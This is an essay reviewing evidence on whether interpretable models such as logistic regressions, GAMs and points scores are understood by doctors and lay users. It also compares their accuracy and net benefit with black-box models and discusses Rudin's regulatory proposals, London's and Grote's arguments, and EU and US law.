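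Logistic regression weights are hard to interpret because they describe log-odds, while people think in risks. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) gave 36 skilled participants the weights of small logistic regressions. The participants could not reliably reproduce what the models did. In the paper's example, the same weight raises one person's risk from 10% to 36% and another's from 25% to 63%, which few people could work out in their heads.

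Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the curve that converts log-odds into risk with a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%. The same weight then adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk, up to the cut-off. Participants solved the tasks much more accurately with this version. On credit data, its AUC was only slightly worse, though its calibration suffered somewhat more. It would suit medicine less well, because every patient with a risk below 6.9% under the logistic model would get a risk of 0%. The average risk in the Ugandan HIV study was 6.4%. A points score with a printed table of risks also spares the doctor the calculation, but doesn't reduce low risks to zero.

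People do much better on easier questions, such as whether a missed payment raises the risk, than when they have to calculate the risk. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants saw four simplified forms of models for loans and online fraud, and had to say how a given condition affected the prediction. Between 92% and 100% of the answers were correct.

### Doctors and additive models

The most relevant study for medicine is by Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*. They trained a GAM with pairs on records from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours. Twelve doctors in Münster, Germany, watched a ten-minute video and then examined eight of the model's 68 plots (four curves and four heat maps).

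The doctors judged whether statements such as "A respiratory rate around 20 is associated with the lowest risk" were true. They were right 83% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Medical specialists scored 89% and residents 78%. The doctors mostly felt certain they had understood the plots, so some were confidently wrong. They complained about curves that jumped up and down and about heat maps with faint differences in colour.

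The doctors also said whether they would keep each plot in the model. Their agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hegselmann and colleagues suspect that some doctors kept only plots that matched medical knowledge, while others kept most of them and planned to treat the predictions with caution. The case for readable models rests partly on experts removing patterns like the asthma effect. If twelve doctors disagree this much about what to remove, the final model will depend heavily on who edits it.

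The shape of a curve affects how hard it is to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort that 144 curves required. The number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs, explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings, so two EBMs with the same number of curves can differ greatly in readability. The ratings measure effort, not understanding, and the curves had no labels, which might have helped. The sample also excluded 26 of the 83 people recruited because they had failed to answer all five questions in a test of reading line graphs.

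### Does a stricter limit widen the gap?

Hegselmann and colleagues had to shrink their model before doctors could review it. The AUCs show what that cost:

| Model | Features | Two-feature terms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network from an earlier study | – | – | 0.870 |
| GAM with pairs | 714 | up to 254,540 | 0.872 |
| GAM with pairs | 34 | up to 561 | 0.852 |
| GAM with pairs, as shown to doctors | 34 | 34 | 0.850 |
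| Logistic regression | 714 | none | 0.848 |
| Logistic regression | 34 | none | 0.794 |

The full GAM matched the neural network, but it had too many graphs for anyone to review, with hundreds of curves and perhaps thousands of heat maps. The version for doctors was 0.020 behind the network. Nearly all of that loss came from using fewer features rather than from dropping heat maps. Logistic regression lost far more, 0.054, from the same reduction in features.

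The test set had only 3,236 stays, so these differences are uncertain. But they fit the results on TabArena, where EBMs come close to boosted trees and simpler linear models fall further behind. A study that reports no accuracy gap for "interpretable models" may therefore have tested much larger models than the ones doctors have in mind.

Even the reduced GAM has 68 plots, and the researchers asked about only eight to keep the questionnaire to a reasonable length. Such a model can reasonably be called interpretable if a team will inspect it before a hospital adopts it, but not if a doctor needs to understand a prediction at the bedside. A tree with 64 leaves is generally easier to follow for a single prediction but harder to inspect as a whole.

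### What is a gap worth?

An AUC gap of 0.02 does not say how many patients would be better off. Net benefit comes closer, because it counts the patients whom a model would lead doctors to treat correctly and subtracts a penalty for treating the others:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number of true cases that the model flags, and FP is the number of false alarms. The threshold p is the lowest risk at which a doctor would treat, where the expected benefit of treatment equals the expected harm. If treating a sick patient does good B and treating a healthy one does harm H, then pB = (1 − p)H, so H/B = p/(1 − p). A doctor whose threshold is 10% therefore considers one unnecessary treatment a ninth as bad as one missed case.

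Take 10,000 invented patients and a threshold of 10%:

| Model | True cases found | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent model | 400 | 1,800 | 0.0400 − 0.0200 = 0.0200 |
| Black box | 420 | 1,890 | 0.0420 − 0.0210 = 0.0210 |

The black box finds 20 more cases, but its 90 extra false alarms cancel out ten of them. Its advantage of 0.001 is equivalent to finding ten more cases among the 10,000 patients with no extra false alarms. That may matter little for a cheap blood test, but it is a strong reason to use the black box when the disease is fatal and a good treatment exists.

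The threshold can change which model is better. If the same 20 extra cases and 90 extra false alarms occurred at a threshold of 20%, each false alarm would offset a quarter of a detected case. The false alarms would then offset 22.5 cases, making the black box slightly worse. In practice the counts would change too, because a higher threshold flags fewer patients. The calculation also assumes that both models' risks are well calibrated around the threshold, since a model that overestimates risk will flag too many people.

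In the HIV study in Uganda, when each model flagged about 5% of patients, the random forest found eight more true cases than the elastic net and raised 17 fewer false alarms. If nine false alarms again count as much as one missed case, that advantage equals finding about 15 more cases per 10,000 patients. The difference between the two models' AUCs was not statistically significant, so the true advantage could be larger or could be zero.

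Net benefit is measured only on the test data, where the inputs are correct and doctors follow the advice. Rudin points out that people make mistakes when they fill in long forms. If 1% of entries are wrong, a score with 130 inputs, like COMPAS, has at least one wrong input 73% of the time, compared with 5% for a score with five inputs. Hospitals can avoid many of these errors by taking the data from electronic records, but courts and small clinics may not be able to.

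Whether doctors act on the advice matters just as much. In the invented example, the transparent model is worth 200 true cases and the black box 210. If doctors always followed the transparent model but ignored the black box for a random 5% of patients, the black box's lead would disappear. If the transparent model's readability led doctors to override good advice, the gap would grow.

### What people prefer, and what they decide

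The form of model people prefer depends on their job. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, people working in finance and risk preferred what the paper calls a directional rule in 57% of assessments and points-based forms in 29%. AI researchers preferred points-based forms in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. The people who design models may therefore favor points scores when the people who use them want something else.

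Clinicians also seem to want explanations. Bell and colleagues cite research in which physicians preferred systems that provided them. In a second experiment in the survey of medical students, 98 students rated different explanations of a neural network used on brain scans. Explanations that gave the reason for one prediction or showed similar cases had a median rating of 6 out of 7, while a picture of the network's general logic had a median of 3. If this holds for tabular data, a doctor may care more about why one patient is at high risk than about seeing the complete model, which a transparent model allows and a black box with explanations does not.

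Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that what matters for patients is being able to share in decisions about treatment. They don't need to read a model to do that. Grote thinks that interpreting statistical summaries would burden patients too much, and that a clinician should explain to them in general terms how the model works.

A preference for explanations is not evidence that they improve decisions. Bell and colleagues cite a field study in which explanations made users more confident but barely affected the quality of their final decisions, and other work in which explanations made people worse at some tasks. Grote cites studies in which faulty algorithms misled clinicians, and notes that junior clinicians tend to defer to a model. Most of this research concerns explanations added to black boxes, so a readable model might improve decisions more. The studies by Bell, Hegselmann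 and Dervovic do not settle this question, because they tested whether people understood a model, not whether they made better decisions with it.

### Rudin's proposals and London's reply

The stricter of two rules Rudin suggests for high-stakes decisions would forbid anyone to deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Companies that sold a black box anyway could be liable for something like false advertising. Because companies earn less from a model that anyone can copy, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. Rudin concedes that too broad a ban could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

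The ban would require regulators to define "the same level of performance". They would have to name a measure, an allowed difference and a minimum number of test patients, because a conveniently chosen measure or a small test set can make unequal models look equal. They would also have to decide how small a model must be to count as interpretable, since a GAM with 714 features might be accurate enough when one small enough to read is not.

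Rudin's milder proposal would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This is easier to enforce, and buyers would learn the accuracy gap for their task. A company could still tune the transparent model carelessly, as many researchers have done with logistic regression. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage that, and this deterrent would work better if outsiders could rerun the comparison.

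By contrast, the philosopher Alex John London holds, according to Grote, that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine, and that hospitals should judge models by the same standards of evidence as other treatments. Doctors often prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. By the same reasoning, a hospital could accept a black-box model once its reliability and clinical benefit are established.

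Grote replies that evidence about a model does not carry over to new settings the way evidence about a drug does. The model can fail at a hospital that labels its data differently or treats different patients. It may also have relied on accidental clues. Grote cites models that seemed to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays but used text markers and the position of patients' shoulders. Opacity makes such faults harder to find before they cause harm. But Grote doubts that very simple models are always feasible, and prefers to build interpretable parts into neural networks. Much of that argument concerns images, where simple models do much worse than they do on tables.

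On tabular data, Rudin and London disagree only when the black box is more accurate. Rudin would ban black boxes only where a transparent model performs equally well, and London's argument gives no reason to choose a black box in that case. When the black box is more accurate, London's standard requires proof of clinical benefit, but most of the medical studies described earlier report only an AUC on patients from the same source as the training data. Most of their black boxes would fail that standard, as would most of their logistic regressions.

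### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans black boxes in medicine. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Rudin notes that the associated "right to an explanation" does not require an interpretable model, and that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate or complete.

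Under the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, an AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Developers must make the device transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, state the device's accuracy in the instructions, and allow for human oversight. These duties do not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates much medical AI as medical devices and has authorised many devices that use neural networks. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The conditions include that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption gives developers a reason to build readable models, although they can still sell an opaque one if the agency authorises it. Neither the AI Act nor the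 American exemption requires developers to report how well a transparent alternative would have performed.
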